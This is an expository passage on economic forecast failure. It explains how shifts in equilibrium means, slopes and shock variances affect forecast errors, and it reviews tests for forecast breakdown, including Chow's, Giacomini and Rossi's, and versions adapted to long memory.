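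The class includes many models that don't carry its name. Hendry and Mizon count ordinary regressions, VARs and the theory-based models that many central banks use. Some models of financial volatility also produce forecasts that return to a fixed average.

Shifts in the long-run mean can harm forecasts most in models that combine growth rates with long-run ratios. Suppose that consumer spending closes a fifth of the gap between its actual and normal ratio to income each quarter, and that easier credit raises the normal ratio by 5 per cent. A model with the old ratio will forecast quarterly spending growth about 1 percentage point too low, quarter after quarter, which is a very large error when spending might usually grow by half a per cent. Clements and Hendry make the general point that shifts in the level of a ratio can be large, while the growth rates being forecast are small.

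A shift in a trend has similar effects. The Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* gives the example of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official fiscal forecaster. After the 2007–9 financial crisis, it kept forecasting that British productivity would grow at its pre-2008 trend rate, but growth stayed slower. On a chart, the successive five-year forecasts point up from the flatter line of outcomes like a hedgehog's spines. The change of trend was unclear at the time, though it is obvious on the chart today. The first output figures were also unreliable, because statisticians fill in results missing from some firms using rules based on the past, which do not allow for a recent shift.

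A better model of the past would not have solved the problem. In the worked example, the model was the exact DGP up to period 100, with no omitted variables and no estimation error, and its forecasts still failed. Castle and colleagues show that this holds for systems of many variables. The forecast of 1 was the conditional expectation, but once the distribution shifted, it was neither right on average nor the most accurate forecast available. Avoiding the first error would have required foreseeing the shift. The later errors were avoidable, since even forecasting no change in y gives an RMSFE of about 1.15 once y has settled around 4, against 2.24 for the old DGP.

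According to Clements and Hendry, a true model can stop being true because a break depends partly on which variables the model includes. If a change in the law moved m, a larger model that included the law and its effect would have constant parameters throughout. The pre-break DGP is therefore exact only for the variables and period it covers.

The pattern is less clear in real forecasts than in the algebra. Castle and colleagues' comparison of forecasts of British annual GDP growth for 2008–11 includes four models without any adjustment for recent errors. The theory implies that bias should make up a large part of their MSFE. In the simple autoregression, where growth depends only on its own past, the average error was −1.13 points and the RMSFE 1.65, so bias accounted for about 47 per cent of the MSFE. It accounted for 36 and 55 per cent in two VARs. But in an autoregression with dummy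 variables for past outliers and shifts, errors in the two directions largely offset each other, so the average error was only −0.26 points and bias made up about 4 per cent of the MSFE. The period covers both the slump and the recovery, so a mean that fell and then rose again could produce this result, but these averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

### Direct and induced shifts

So far m has moved on its own. Many modellers write the equation with an intercept instead:

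y(t) = a + by(t−1) + e(t)

In a first-order autoregression with intercept a and slope b, the long-run mean is a/(1 − b). With an intercept of 2 and a slope of 0.5, the mean is 4. It can fall to 2 because the intercept drops to 1, or because the slope drops to 0 while the intercept stays at 2. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, call the change through the intercept a direct shift and the change through the slope an induced shift.

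| | Intercept | Slope | Mean | Average one-step errors of the old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct shift | 2 to 1 | stays at 0.5 | 4 to 2 | −1, −1, −1, ... |
| Induced shift | stays at 2 | 0.5 to 0 | 4 to 2 | −2, −1, −1, ... |

Both shifts lead to the same long-run mean and the same lasting forecast bias. Only the first forecast error differs, and when shocks have a standard deviation of 1, an observer could not use that difference to tell the shifts apart.

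A change in the slope does much more damage to forecasts when it induces a shift in the long-run mean. In a simulation for their 2012 paper, Hendry and Mizon halved the slope from 0.8 to 0.4. With an intercept of 0, the mean stayed at 0 and the forecasts barely suffered. With an intercept of 10, the same change moved the mean from 50 to about 17. In this second case, their equation implies average errors of −20, −12 and −8.8 in the first three periods. Each of the first five forecasts was above the previous outcome, even though the series was falling steeply.

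Clements and Hendry's original taxonomy dealt with shifts at the forecast origin. The 2024 paper revises it for earlier shifts, inside the estimation sample, and finds that these can cause forecasts to fail even if no new shift occurs. One reason is that the estimated mean may mix old and new values. Another is that y may still be far from its new mean when forecasting starts, so a wrong slope pushes the forecasts in one direction. In a settled economy, a wrong slope causes no systematic error because y is at its mean on average.

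One of the paper's simulations shows the size of this effect. The intercept is 5 throughout. The slope is 0.9 for 30 periods, 0.4 for ten and 0.9 again for the last five, so the mean goes from 50 to about 8 and back to 50. When forecasting starts, y has recovered only to about 25 on average. A model with the right mean of 50 but a slope of 0.8 would forecast about 30, when the average outcome is about 28. In a contrasting simulation, the slope stays at 0.9 and the intercept falls from 5 to 0 and then returns to 5. Castle and colleagues compared four ways of handling the breaks, and their one-step RMSFEs over 10,000 simulated samples were:

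| | True form and break dates known | Breaks ignored | Mean shifts only | Mean shifts and slope changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induced shifts | 1.24 | 2.50 | 2.90 | 1.50 |
| Direct shifts | 1.08 | 2.16 | 1.10 | 1.33 |

Modelling the shifts as changes in the mean alone worked very well when the shifts were direct, but did worse than ignoring them when they were induced.

Ignoring an old break can do little harm, because the estimated slope adapts. Suppose that y in the running example spends 50 periods around 0 and 50 around 4, and the forecaster fits one equation to all 100. The estimated mean is about 2. Since y stays on one side of 2 for long stretches, it looks very persistent, and the estimated slope rises from 0.5 to about 0.87. From a value of 4, the model then forecasts about 3.75, only a quarter of a point too low. The wrong mean has little effect because the forecasts stay close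 to the latest value.

A puzzle in forecasting British monthly GDP prompted the 2024 paper. Castle and colleagues regressed the logarithm of GDP on its previous value, using data for 2019 and 2020, and made one-step forecasts for January 2021 to June 2022. The equation fitted the lockdown period very badly but forecast well, with errors far smaller than its fit implied. They then ran an automatic search that tried dummy variables for every month and kept seven, three for single months and four for lasting steps. The new equation tracked the collapse closely, with a residual standard error of 0.2 per cent, but its forecasts were very poor relative to both its fit and the simple equation's forecasts.

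Both equations were used to forecast the same outcomes, so a new break after December 2020 cannot explain why only one failed. The reason was that they modelled the earlier data differently. Castle and colleagues attribute the simple equation's success to a slope pushed towards 1, though their estimate was only about 0.8. The lockdown months must also have inflated that equation's errors within its sample, which made its later forecasts look good by comparison.

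They wrongly suspected that the step dummies were capturing changed dynamics rather than direct shifts. Allowing the slope to change did not repair the GDP forecasts, and they eventually dropped all the steps, using judgement to keep dummies for only two or three months of 2020. The GDP case therefore shows that a better fit can come with worse forecasts, but it is not an example of an induced shift.

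Their other applications give mixed support. For British unemployment, replacing a step in 1974 with a change in slope cut the RMSFE for the 12 years after 2009 from 0.65 to 0.40 percentage points. For wage growth in 2010–18, allowing for changed slopes reduced the RMSFE from 3.36 to 2.59, but an equation that ignored all the breaks did even better, at 1.89.

### Variables from outside the model

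Many models take some variables, such as oil prices or exchange rates, from outside, so the forecaster has to forecast them separately or borrow someone else's forecasts. In *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, Hendry and Mizon (2011) show that including the right outside variables and knowing their future values does not necessarily make a model less prone to forecast failure.

One of their simulations uses an equation with no intercept:

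y(t) = 0.5y(t−1) + z(t) + e(t)

The outside variable z averages 5, so y averages 10. The slope on the previous value of y then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which raises the mean of y to 20. One forecaster knows the old equation exactly and knows the next value of z. The forecast error is 0.25y(100) plus the shock, and it averages 2.5. A second forecaster leaves out z and uses only an intercept and the previous value of y. Those forecasts average 10 when the outcome averages 12.5, so the mean error is also 2.5. Leaving out z makes the errors more variable but does not add to the bias. When Hendry and Mizon set the average of z to 0, neither model failed after the same change in slope.

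Including z does help if its own mean shifts. Suppose the slope stays at 0.5 and the mean of z rises from 5 to 7. A forecaster who knows the future values of z makes no systematic error, while one who omits z forecasts y 2 points too low on average. A forecaster who has to predict z gains only if the predictions are closer to 7 than the old mean of 5. Predicting 6 halves the bias, predicting 5 leaves it at 2, and predicting 10 makes the forecasts of y too high by 3. Even the right model can therefore fail if the oil price forecast is bad.

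Forecasts of a variable y can fail even when y has not shifted. Hendry gives the case of a model that includes an irrelevant variable. If a chance correlation in the sample gives that variable a coefficient of 0.5 and its mean later rises by 4, the forecasts become 2 points too high, although y behaves as before. The failure is evidence of a shift somewhere in the economy, but not in y.

It is harder still to work out which parameters changed. Hendry and Mizon's fullest version of the taxonomy has 19 sources of error, and they put the number of possible combinations at about 3.3 × 10¹⁷. That figure counts every ordering of the same sources separately. Ignoring order, there are 524,287 combinations, which is still far too many to distinguish with a few forecast errors. In their 2012 paper, Hendry and Mizon produced almost the same slump in two ways, with the mean of the series dropping from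 50 to 17 each time. The slope and the effect of the outside variable fell in both cases, but the intercept fell in only one.

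## Structural changes that forecasts do not reveal

Forecasts can stay about as accurate as before even when the economy changes a great deal. Suppose the slope in the running example falls from 0.5 to 0 just after period 100, while the equilibrium mean stays at 0 and the shocks stay the same size. If y is the gap between inflation and its target, half of each period's gap used to carry over into the next, and now none does.

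A forecaster who keeps the old model still forecasts 0.5y(t−1), but the outcome is now just e(t), so the error is e(t) − 0.5y(t−1). Both terms average zero, so the forecasts are not biased. From the second period on, y(t−1) is also just a shock with a variance of 1. The error variance is 1 + 0.5² × 1 = 1.25, and the RMSFE is 1.12, compared with 1 before the break.

With 20 forecasts and the earlier threshold of 1.25 for the RMSFE, the forecaster would diagnose failure only about one time in five. They would need roughly 270 forecasts, or nearly 70 years of quarterly forecasts, to have an 80 per cent chance of diagnosing it at the same false alarm rate.

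Under Hendry and Mizon's general rule, a change in the coefficient on a variable that averages zero raises the error variance by the square of the change times the variance of the variable. Opposite changes can therefore produce the same error variance. If the slope had risen from 0.5 to 0.8, the variance of y would have risen to 2.78, and the error variance would have been 1 + 0.3² × 2.78, which is 1.25 again. The RMSFE can therefore be the same whether inflation gaps vanish at once or 41 per cent of a gap remains after four periods.

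At longer horizons the fall in the slope even improves the forecasts. Shocks no longer accumulate, so the four-step RMSFE drops from 1.15 to 1.00. An observer who looks only for deterioration will miss such changes. Casini (2018), in *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure*, also counts sustained improvement as forecast instability. In an example from American credit markets, one component of the gap between interest rates on risky and safe bonds predicted economic activity better in 1985–2010 than over the full sample from 1973, possibly because the bond market had developed.

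### How often tests find such breaks

Hendry used a simulation to measure how hard these changes are to detect. His artificial economy has two variables, each of which depends on the previous values of both. Every coefficient but one changes sign halfway through the sample, while the average of each variable stays at zero.

| Effect on the next period | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
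| First variable on itself | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Second variable on the first | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| First variable on the second | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Second variable on itself | −0.25 | 0.25 |

He generated 1,000 samples of 120 observations, fitted a vector autoregression to each, and ran Chow tests, which are standard tests for constant parameters. He used the critical values for a known break date, which give the tests their best chance of detecting a break. In samples without a break, the tests rejected constancy about as often as they should at both the 5 and the 1 per cent levels. In samples with the break, they rejected it less than 25 per cent of the time even at the most favourable date, so an econometrician who knew when the break occurred would usually have missed it.

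Hendry and Santos (2008), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, showed that structural changes that leave the means unchanged can be much harder to detect than location shifts. They changed every slope and both intercepts in a two-variable system for the last quarter of the sample, choosing values that kept the two means at 3.75 and 0.625. Although the intercepts moved by about 100 times the standard deviation of the shocks, a Chow test at the 1 per cent level rejected constancy in under 13 per cent of samples. They then kept the slopes fixed and moved the intercepts by only five standard deviations, which shifted the means. The test rejected constancy almost every time, even when the shift lasted for a single period.

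The comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast. An intercept shift of five standard deviations immediately produces an error of that size, which almost any test would detect. The very large intercept changes in the other case are misleading because the new slopes cancel them. Hendry and Santos's coefficients imply that the old equations' one-step RMSFE would rise by only about 17 per cent for one variable and 5 per cent for the other, so there was little loss of forecast accuracy for the test to detect.

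The low rejection rates also depend on the choice of test. Hendry's tests compare sums of squared residuals as the sample grows, so they respond to larger errors. An econometrician could instead estimate the coefficients separately for the two halves of the sample and compare them. In Hendry's second equation the coefficients change by 0.4 and 0.5, and with 60 observations in each half the standard errors of these differences are only about 0.15 and 0.17. If the date of the break were known, a joint test at the 5 per cent level would find it more than 90 per cent of the time. Hendry's simulation therefore supports the conclusion that such a break is hard to see in the size of the errors, which is narrower than his claim of "near undetectability".

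Hendry and Santos recommend a similar comparison, in which the model is re-estimated on a short window of recent data. They write that a moving window "would certainly detect" such breaks, which seems too strong. In the running example, 20 observations after the fall in the slope would give an estimate near 0 with a standard error of about 0.22. A forecaster who tested this estimate against the old value of 0.5 would find the change roughly 60 per cent of the time, which is much better than one time in five but far from certain. Bação (2006), in *The Performance of Structural Change Tests*, also found, by algebra and simulation, that the Chow test has difficulty with first-order autoregressions like the one in the running example. Economists have used such models to judge whether inflation has become more or less persistent.

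### Wrong answers about policy

A forecaster may not mind missing a change that barely affects forecasts. The change matters more to someone who uses the model to decide policy, because the slopes determine how the economy responds to an intervention. Economists summarise this with impulse responses, the paths that the variables follow after a single shock.

Estimates from a sample that spans a break mix the two regimes. In the running example, a sample divided equally between slopes of 0.5 and 0 gives an estimated slope of about 0.29. The model then implies that about 29 per cent of a shock remains after one period, although the true share was 50 per cent before the break and zero after it.

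Hendry's two-variable economy gives worse results. Before the break, a shock to the first variable lowers the second by a fifth of the shock's size in the next period. After the break, it raises the second by the same amount. The full-sample estimate of this effect averages only about 0.03, so a policymaker would conclude that the first variable hardly affects the second. In roughly a third of samples, the estimate would by chance have the wrong sign for the new regime. When Hendry plotted the responses over ten periods, most had changed sign at the break, and those from the fitted model sometimes resembled the old regime and sometimes the new one. Hendry and Mizon add that the danger may be greater in models of changes than in models of levels. Averages play a small role in models of changes, so a change in slopes is less likely to shift a mean and be detected that way.

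A policy change can later expose the hidden break. Suppose the slope in the running example has already fallen to 0 unnoticed, and the government then adopts a policy that adds 1 to y every period. The old model, with its slope of 0.5, implies that the average of y will rise by 2, but it rises by only 1. Once y has settled around 1, the model forecasts 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which is 0.5 too high on average. An observer would think the problem began with the policy, although the slope had changed earlier. Hendry and Mizon expect researchers to learn from such episodes quickly, since most policy changes involve shifts in averages, but they admit that this is "cold comfort to the policy maker".

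### Breaks that cancel out or end quickly

Hendry and Santos chose intercepts and slopes that offset each other. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows that a change in a coefficient can also offset a change in variance. Suppose a forecaster believes that y is unpredictable and always forecasts 0. At first this is correct, and the shocks to y have a variance of 1.25. Then another variable, x, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, begins to affect y one period later with a coefficient of 0.5, while the variance of the shocks falls to 1. The average squared error is 1.25 before the change and 1 + 0.5² × 1 = 1.25 after it, so it does not reveal that y has become partly predictable. A forecaster who knew about x could reduce the RMSFE from 1.12 to 1.

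Exact cancellation would be a coincidence. With only 20 or 40 forecasts, though, an approximate one is enough to hide a change.

Errors can also cancel over time. Rossi plots American inflation forecasts made two quarters ahead by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters. Both were too low in the 1970s and then too high for about two decades after 1980. Over the whole period the errors average close to zero, and a traditional test did not detect systematic error, with p-values of about 0.8. When Rossi applied the test to shorter windows and allowed for the repeated testing, it rejected the hypothesis of no systematic error for both sets of forecasts. Someone who reports only the average error can miss two large shifts in opposite directions that would be obvious from the RMSFE, because squared errors are never negative and so cannot cancel.

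The RMSFE can also fail to reveal short-lived shifts. Casini imagines a method that forecasts well from the mid-1980s, badly in 2007–12 and well again afterwards. Over a long evaluation period, the good years dilute the bad ones. Suppose, in the running example, that the equilibrium mean rises from 0 to 4 for one year in 20 years of quarterly forecasts. The MSFE is 5 in that year and 1 in the others, which averages to 1.2 and gives an RMSFE of 1.10. With 80 forecasts, the threshold for a 5 per cent false alarm rate is 1.13, so the forecaster would probably not diagnose failure. For the bad year alone, the RMSFE is 2.24, above the threshold of 1.54.

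However, the forecaster would not know in advance which year to examine. Testing twenty separate years gives a probability of about 64 per cent of at least one false alarm. To bring that probability back to 5 per cent, the forecaster would have to raise the threshold for a single year to about 2.02. A shift of this size would still exceed the new threshold more often than not, but many smaller shifts would not.

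### Worse forecasts with the same coefficients

Forecasts can also deteriorate when the equation behind them is as good as before. The simplest reason is that the shocks become larger. If the shock variance in the running example rises from 1 to 1.25, the one-step error variance does too, and the RMSFE rises from 1 to 1.12, the same increase as from the complete loss of persistence.

Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, find that this asymmetry is general. A change in the shock variance directly affects the average squared error, whereas a change in a coefficient affects it only through its square. A small rise in variance can therefore cause a forecast breakdown, but a change in the coefficients must be large to cause one. Their test does not distinguish between the two causes. After a rise in variance, a forecaster who publishes a single number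 and dislikes errors in either direction equally may have no reason to change the model, because the best forecast does not depend on the variance. If the forecaster also publishes a range of likely outcomes, that range is now too narrow and needs revising.

The one-step RMSFE alone does not separate these cases, but other features of the errors differ. These are the values in the running example once y has settled into its new pattern, for a forecaster who keeps the old model:

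| Change | Average one-step error | One-step RMSFE | Four-step RMSFE | Correlation between successive one-step errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1.15 | 0 |
| Slope falls from 0.5 to 0 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.00 | −0.4 |
| Slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.63 | 0.4 |
| Shock variance rises from 1 to 1.25 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.29 | 0 |
| Mean rises from 0 to 4 | 2 | 2.24 | 3.92 | 0 |

Only the shift in the mean can be detected quickly. An observer could in principle use the last two columns to tell a changed slope from larger shocks, but this requires many forecasts. With 20 forecasts, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.22, so even a true value of −0.4 would often look like chance.

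Variables outside the model can have the same effect as larger shocks. In the earlier example of consumer spending, the forecaster left out credit growth. If the standard deviation of credit growth doubles but its average stays the same, the error variance rises from 2 to 5 and the RMSFE from 1.41 to 2.24, even though households respond to income and credit as before. Rossi describes the general case and points out that a test for breaks in the coefficients would find none, because the coefficients have not changed.

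In other cases, forecasts get worse even though the DGP has not changed. Rossi describes a forecaster who always predicts a country's average growth rate. The forecasts are good in normal times, too low in booms and too high in recessions, so their accuracy varies with the business cycle even if the cycle itself never changes. A linear model of an economy that regularly switches between two states can behave the same way. Faulty data at the forecast origin can also make forecasts inaccurate without any change in the economy.

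### Rossi's argument and Clements and Hendry's

Rossi concludes from such examples that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting performance to change. They are not sufficient because their effects can cancel, and not necessary because performance can change while the parameters stay constant. (Her text swaps these two reasons, but her examples make the logic clear.) She extends the point to comparisons between models, where a break may bias one model's forecasts by just enough to match the estimation error in the other's, so that their ranking does not change.

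Rossi uses "parameters" to mean the coefficients that interest the researcher, such as the effect of unemployment on inflation. This excludes the variance of the shocks, although that variance is a parameter of the DGP and a change in it is a structural break in Clements and Hendry's sense. Part of the "not necessary" claim therefore depends on this narrower definition, but the example of the constant growth forecast and the failures caused by bad data or chance do not.

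Rossi largely agrees with Clements and Hendry that structural change is not sufficient for forecast failure. In Hendry's simulation, large breaks have little effect on forecasts, and Rossi endorses the view that location shifts do the most damage. In her algebraic examples, the variables average zero or the forecaster knows their future values, and none of the examples involves a shift in the mean of y. A large shift in that mean is much harder to hide. In the running example, the fall in the slope adds 0.25 to the MSFE, and a fall in the shock variance from 1 to 0.8 would conceal it. The shift in the mean from 0 to 4 adds 4, so the MSFE would be four times its old level even if there were no shocks.

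*Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) works out when a forecaster should ignore a small location shift. Suppose a variable fluctuates independently around a mean with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean shifts after 80 of 100 observations. A forecaster can average all 100 observations, which biases the forecast towards the old mean, or only the last 20, which gives a noisier estimate. Using all the data adds 0.64 times the squared shift plus 0.01 to the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), and using only the recent data adds 0.05. The two are equal when the shift is 0.25, so ignoring the break gives a more accurate forecast when the shift is smaller than that.

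Boot and Pick test whether a break is large enough to matter in this sense. Their test also takes into account the values of the explanatory variables at the time of the forecast. If one coefficient rises by 0.3 and another falls by 0.3, and both variables currently equal 2, the forecast does not change. Across a large database of American macroeconomic and financial series, they found that breaks important for forecasting were two to three times rarer than a standard test for parameter breaks indicated. A stricter test naturally finds fewer breaks, but forecasts that allowed only for the breaks their test found also had a substantially lower average MSFE than forecasts that allowed for all those the standard test found.

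Rossi advises evaluating forecasts directly, over short stretches of time, rather than testing for breaks in the coefficients. This suits people who only want good forecasts, but it is less suitable for finding out whether the economy has changed, since an econometrician who followed it could miss a reversal of nearly every relationship in Hendry's artificial economy. Rossi allows for this, citing Francis Diebold's argument that researchers studying a specific feature, such as parameter stability, may do better with tests on the estimation sample.

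## Testing whether forecast errors have grown too much

Tests of forecast failure compare a forecaster's errors with those expected if nothing had changed. Statisticians judge such a test by its size, which is how often it signals a change when none has happened, and its power, which is how often it detects a real change. The user chooses a nominal size, usually 5 per cent, but the actual size can be higher if the data violate the test's assumptions. Researchers measure size and power by running the test on thousands of simulated samples.

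### Chow's predictive test

The econometrician Gregory Chow proposed the standard test in 1960. With many observations after a suspected break, an econometrician can estimate the equation separately for the two periods and compare the coefficients. Forecasters often have only a few new observations, so Chow also gave a predictive version:

1. Fit the equation, with its k coefficients, to the first T observations and add up the squared residuals. Call the sum S1.
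2. Add the H new observations, fit the equation again to all T + H, and call the new sum S2.
3. Calculate F = [(S2 − S1)/H] / [S1/(T − k)].

If nothing has changed, each new observation adds about one shock variance to the sum, so F should be near 1. If the old equation no longer fits, the new observations add much more.

When T is large, a simpler form gives nearly the same answer:

C = (sum of the H squared forecast errors) / (in-sample error variance)

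If the shocks are normal and nothing has changed, C follows a chi-squared distribution with H degrees of freedom, whose mean is H. With four forecasts, C would then exceed 9.49 only 5 per cent of the time.

In the running example, suppose y(100) is 2 and the next four shocks are 0.6, −1.2, 0.3 and −0.5. The forecaster keeps the old model, with a mean of 0 and a slope of 0.5. The shock variance is 1, so C is the sum of the squared forecast errors.

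| Change after period 100 | The four one-step errors | C for these errors | Average C | Chance that C exceeds 9.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, −1.2, 0.3, −0.5 | 2.1 | 4 | 5% |
| Mean rises from 0 to 4 | 2.6, 0.8, 2.3, 1.5 | 14.9 | 20 | 91% |
| Slope falls from 0.5 to 0 | −0.4, −1.5, 0.9, −0.65 | 3.6 | 5 | 12% |

The last two figures for the slope change apply once y has settled into its new pattern. Four forecasts are enough to detect the location shift nine times out of ten, but the slope change is as hard to detect as the previous section suggests.

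A rejection alone is not enough to determine its cause. If the shock variance rose from 1 to 1.25, the average of C would also be 5. A single error of 3.1 pushes C over the threshold even if the other three errors are zero, so one strike or one bad data release can cause a rejection.

The simple form also leaves out uncertainty about the coefficients and the shock variance. The omission matters little with 100 observations. With only 20 observations and two coefficients, allowing for uncertainty about the variance alone raises the threshold from 9.49 to about 11.7, so a forecaster who used 9.49 would get too many false alarms.

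### The forecast breakdown test

Chow's test assumes that the equation is correct and that its errors are independent and have constant variance. Few forecasting models meet these conditions. Giacomini and Rossi devised a test that doesn't require them. It compares how well a model forecasts with how well it fit the earlier data, so even an incorrect model can pass if its errors haven't grown.

The forecaster first chooses a loss function, which measures how bad an error is. The usual choice is the squared error. The forecaster then divides the data into m observations for the first estimation and n later periods to forecast, and proceeds as follows:

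1. At each forecast origin, estimate the model and forecast τ periods ahead.
2. When the outcome arrives, calculate the loss.
3. Subtract the model's average loss within the sample used to estimate it. The difference is the surprise loss.
4. Average the n surprise losses and calculate t = √n × (average surprise loss) / σ̂.
5. Diagnose a breakdown if t exceeds 1.645, the 5 per cent threshold for a one-sided test.

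The test is one-sided because only a deterioration counts as a breakdown. The term σ̂ measures how much the average surprise loss would vary by chance. Its square is the long-run variance of the losses times a multiplier that depends on how the forecaster updates the model. The long-run variance allows for correlation between neighbouring losses.

| Scheme | Data used for each estimation | Multiplier | Multiplier for m = 100, n = 50 |
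|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The first m observations | 1 + n/m | 1.50 |
| Recursive | All observations so far | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rolling | The latest m observations | 1 − (n/m)²/3 if n is less than m, otherwise 2m/(3n) | 0.92 |

The fixed scheme has the largest multiplier because the forecaster subtracts the same in-sample average every time. If that average is too low, all n surprise losses are too high, and averaging them does not remove the error.

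Suppose a forecaster in the running example uses the fixed scheme with 100 observations for estimation and 20 forecasts, and the mean rises from 0 to 4 just after period 100. The average loss rises from 1 to 5, so the surprise loss averages 4. The squared errors have a variance of 18. Multiplying this by 1.2 and taking the square root gives a σ̂ of about 4.6 and a t of about 3.8, well above the threshold. After the fall in the slope, the surprise loss averages only 0.25 and t would typically be about 0.5. These figures are rough, since squared errors have a skewed distribution and 20 forecasts are few for a test that relies on large samples.

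For a linear model and squared errors, the expected surprise loss has three parts:

expected surprise loss = rise in the shock variance + loss caused by changed coefficients + overfitting

Giacomini and Rossi consider instabilities the main causes of breakdowns, but overfitting can cause a false alarm when nothing has changed. Estimation chooses the coefficients that minimize the in-sample squared errors. With k coefficients estimated from m observations, the average squared residual is below the shock variance by a fraction of about k/m, and the average squared forecast error is above it by about the same fraction. The surprise loss, which is the difference between the two averages, is therefore about 2k/m times the shock variance.

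With two coefficients and 100 observations, the effect of overfitting is only 0.04. With ten coefficients it is 0.2, which over 100 forecasts raises the average t-statistic from 0 to about 1. The test would then raise a false alarm about one time in four. Giacomini and Rossi's correction for overfitting removes this effect from the statistic.

Coefficients can change without making forecasts worse, and larger shocks can make forecasts worse, so a forecaster who wants to know what happened needs a test for breaks in the coefficients as well as a breakdown test. If both tests reject, changed coefficients probably contributed to the worse forecasts. If only the breakdown test rejects, larger shocks are a likely explanation, but the coefficient test may also have had too little power to detect a break.

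### Predicting the next breakdown

The same surprise losses can show whether future forecasts are likely to be worse than usual. The forecaster regresses them on variables known at each forecast origin:

surprise loss(t+τ) = c + d × x(t) + error

Here x might be a recent surprise loss or the recent volatility of inflation. If d differs significantly from zero, x helps to predict breakdowns. Putting the latest value of x into the equation gives the expected surprise loss for the next forecast, with a margin of uncertainty. In the running example, surprise losses average 4 in every period after the location shift, so recent losses would help to predict later ones, but not the first.

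Giacomini and Rossi applied their methods to forecasts of US inflation from the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment. They found evidence of a breakdown and linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve sets interest rates in response to the economy.

This adds to Atkeson and Ohanian's comparison with a no-change rule, because the breakdown test compares the Phillips curve with its own earlier fit instead of with another forecast. The explanation for the breakdown is less certain. A change in the Federal Reserve's behaviour is a structural break, while volatile inflation may just mean larger shocks. Policy and volatility also changed in the same decades, so a regression can't easily separate their effects.

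### Short episodes, unknown dates and slow-moving data

Casini designed a test for the short-lived failures that an average over the whole forecast period hides. It divides the forecast period into short blocks, averages the surprise losses within each, and uses the largest difference between blocks as its statistic.

In the earlier example, the mean surprise loss rises from 0 to 4 for one of the 20 years. The average over all 80 forecasts is then 0.2, only about 1.3 times its standard deviation when nothing has changed. The block comparison gives a much clearer signal, because the bad year's average is 4 higher than the previous year's, which is about four times the standard deviation that the difference between neighbouring years would ordinarily have.

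The largest of many differences will often be big by chance, so Casini takes the threshold from extreme value theory, which describes how the maximum of many random quantities behaves. In most theory for forecast tests, the forecast record grows longer and longer. Casini instead fixes its length and lets observations arrive more and more often within it. If nothing has changed, the path of losses becomes smooth in the limit, so a jump in it is evidence of instability. In Casini's simulations, the gains in power over earlier tests were largest for short episodes and for those near the end of the sample. Forecasters most need a test to work near the end, because recent failures matter most for the next forecast.

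With a fixed scheme, the breakdown test is also weaker if the economy changes after forecasting begins. The test checks for a change in the average loss at the date when estimation ends and forecasting begins, so a later break leaves good forecasts among the bad ones. In the example with 20 forecasts, delaying the location shift until halfway through cuts the average surprise loss from 4 to 2. The jump in the losses also counts as variability and inflates σ̂. Together these effects reduce t from about 3.8 to about 2.2, or less if σ̂ also allows for the correlation that the jump creates. A larger break inflates σ̂ more, so it can be harder to detect than a smaller one.

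In 2012 Barbara Rossi and Atsushi Inoue proposed calculating the statistic for every plausible break date and taking the largest value. Perron and Yamamoto (2021), in *Testing for Changes in Forecasting Performance*, search more widely, over both estimation samples and break dates. For each of many possible samples, they find the date at which the average out-of-sample loss changes most, and their statistic is the largest value across all samples and dates. Such a wide search requires a higher threshold. For a version of the test adapted to persistent data, the 5 per cent threshold is a little over 9, while the threshold for a comparison at one date chosen in advance is ordinarily 3.84.

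Perron and Yamamoto also recommend the fixed scheme for all such tests, because the other schemes let data from after the break into the benchmark. In the running example, suppose the mean rises from 0 to 4 and the forecaster uses a rolling window of 100 observations. After 50 periods, half the window predates the break. The estimated mean is about 2 and the estimated slope about 0.87, as in the earlier example of an ignored break. The average squared forecast error is about 1.25, but so is the average squared residual within the window, because the equation fits both halves equally badly. The surprise loss is therefore about zero, compared with 4 for a forecaster who kept the original estimates.

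A drawback of this recommendation is that a test with a fixed scheme does not evaluate the forecasts people publish, since hardly any forecaster leaves a model untouched for years. It checks whether an old description of the economy still works. That makes it less useful for judging a forecaster, but the right choice for finding out whether the economy has changed.

### False alarms in persistent series

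Long memory is a form of persistence in which the effects of shocks fade very slowly. In a series with strong long memory, the correlation between values 100 periods apart can still be about 40 per cent of the correlation between neighbouring values, whereas in the running example it is practically zero. Such a series can stay above or below its average for long stretches, which is easy to mistake for a shift in its mean.

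Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024), in *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*, show that squared forecast errors can inherit long memory. They measure memory by a number d, which ranges from 0 for none to just under 0.5. If the series and its forecast have the same d and no combination of them removes the memory, the squared errors of a biased forecast also have memory d, while those of an unbiased forecast have memory 2d − 0.5, or zero if that is negative. For a series with a d of 0.4, the squared errors have a memory of 0.4 if the forecasts are biased and 0.3 if they are unbiased. Ordinary estimates of the long-run variance do not allow for this persistence, so σ̂ is too small.

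Kreye and Sibbertsen kept Perron and Yamamoto's double search but replaced the variance estimate and the method of dating the break with versions that allow for long memory. They compared the two tests on 2,000 simulated samples of 500 observations for each of 20 combinations of long memory and ordinary short-run persistence. None of the samples contained a break.

| Nominal size | Actual size of the standard test | Actual size of the long-memory test |
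|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.2–17.4% | 7.2–13.0% |
| 5% | 5.9–11.0% | 4.1–7.1% |
| 1% | 1.3–5.0% | 0.5–2.2% |

At the 5 per cent level, long memory at worst doubled the standard test's false alarm rate. At the stricter 1 per cent level, the rate was up to five times what it should have been. The long-memory test was also more powerful than the standard test in samples with a shift in the mean. When memory was strongest, the standard test even lost power as the shift grew. When only the variance changed, the two tests performed about equally.

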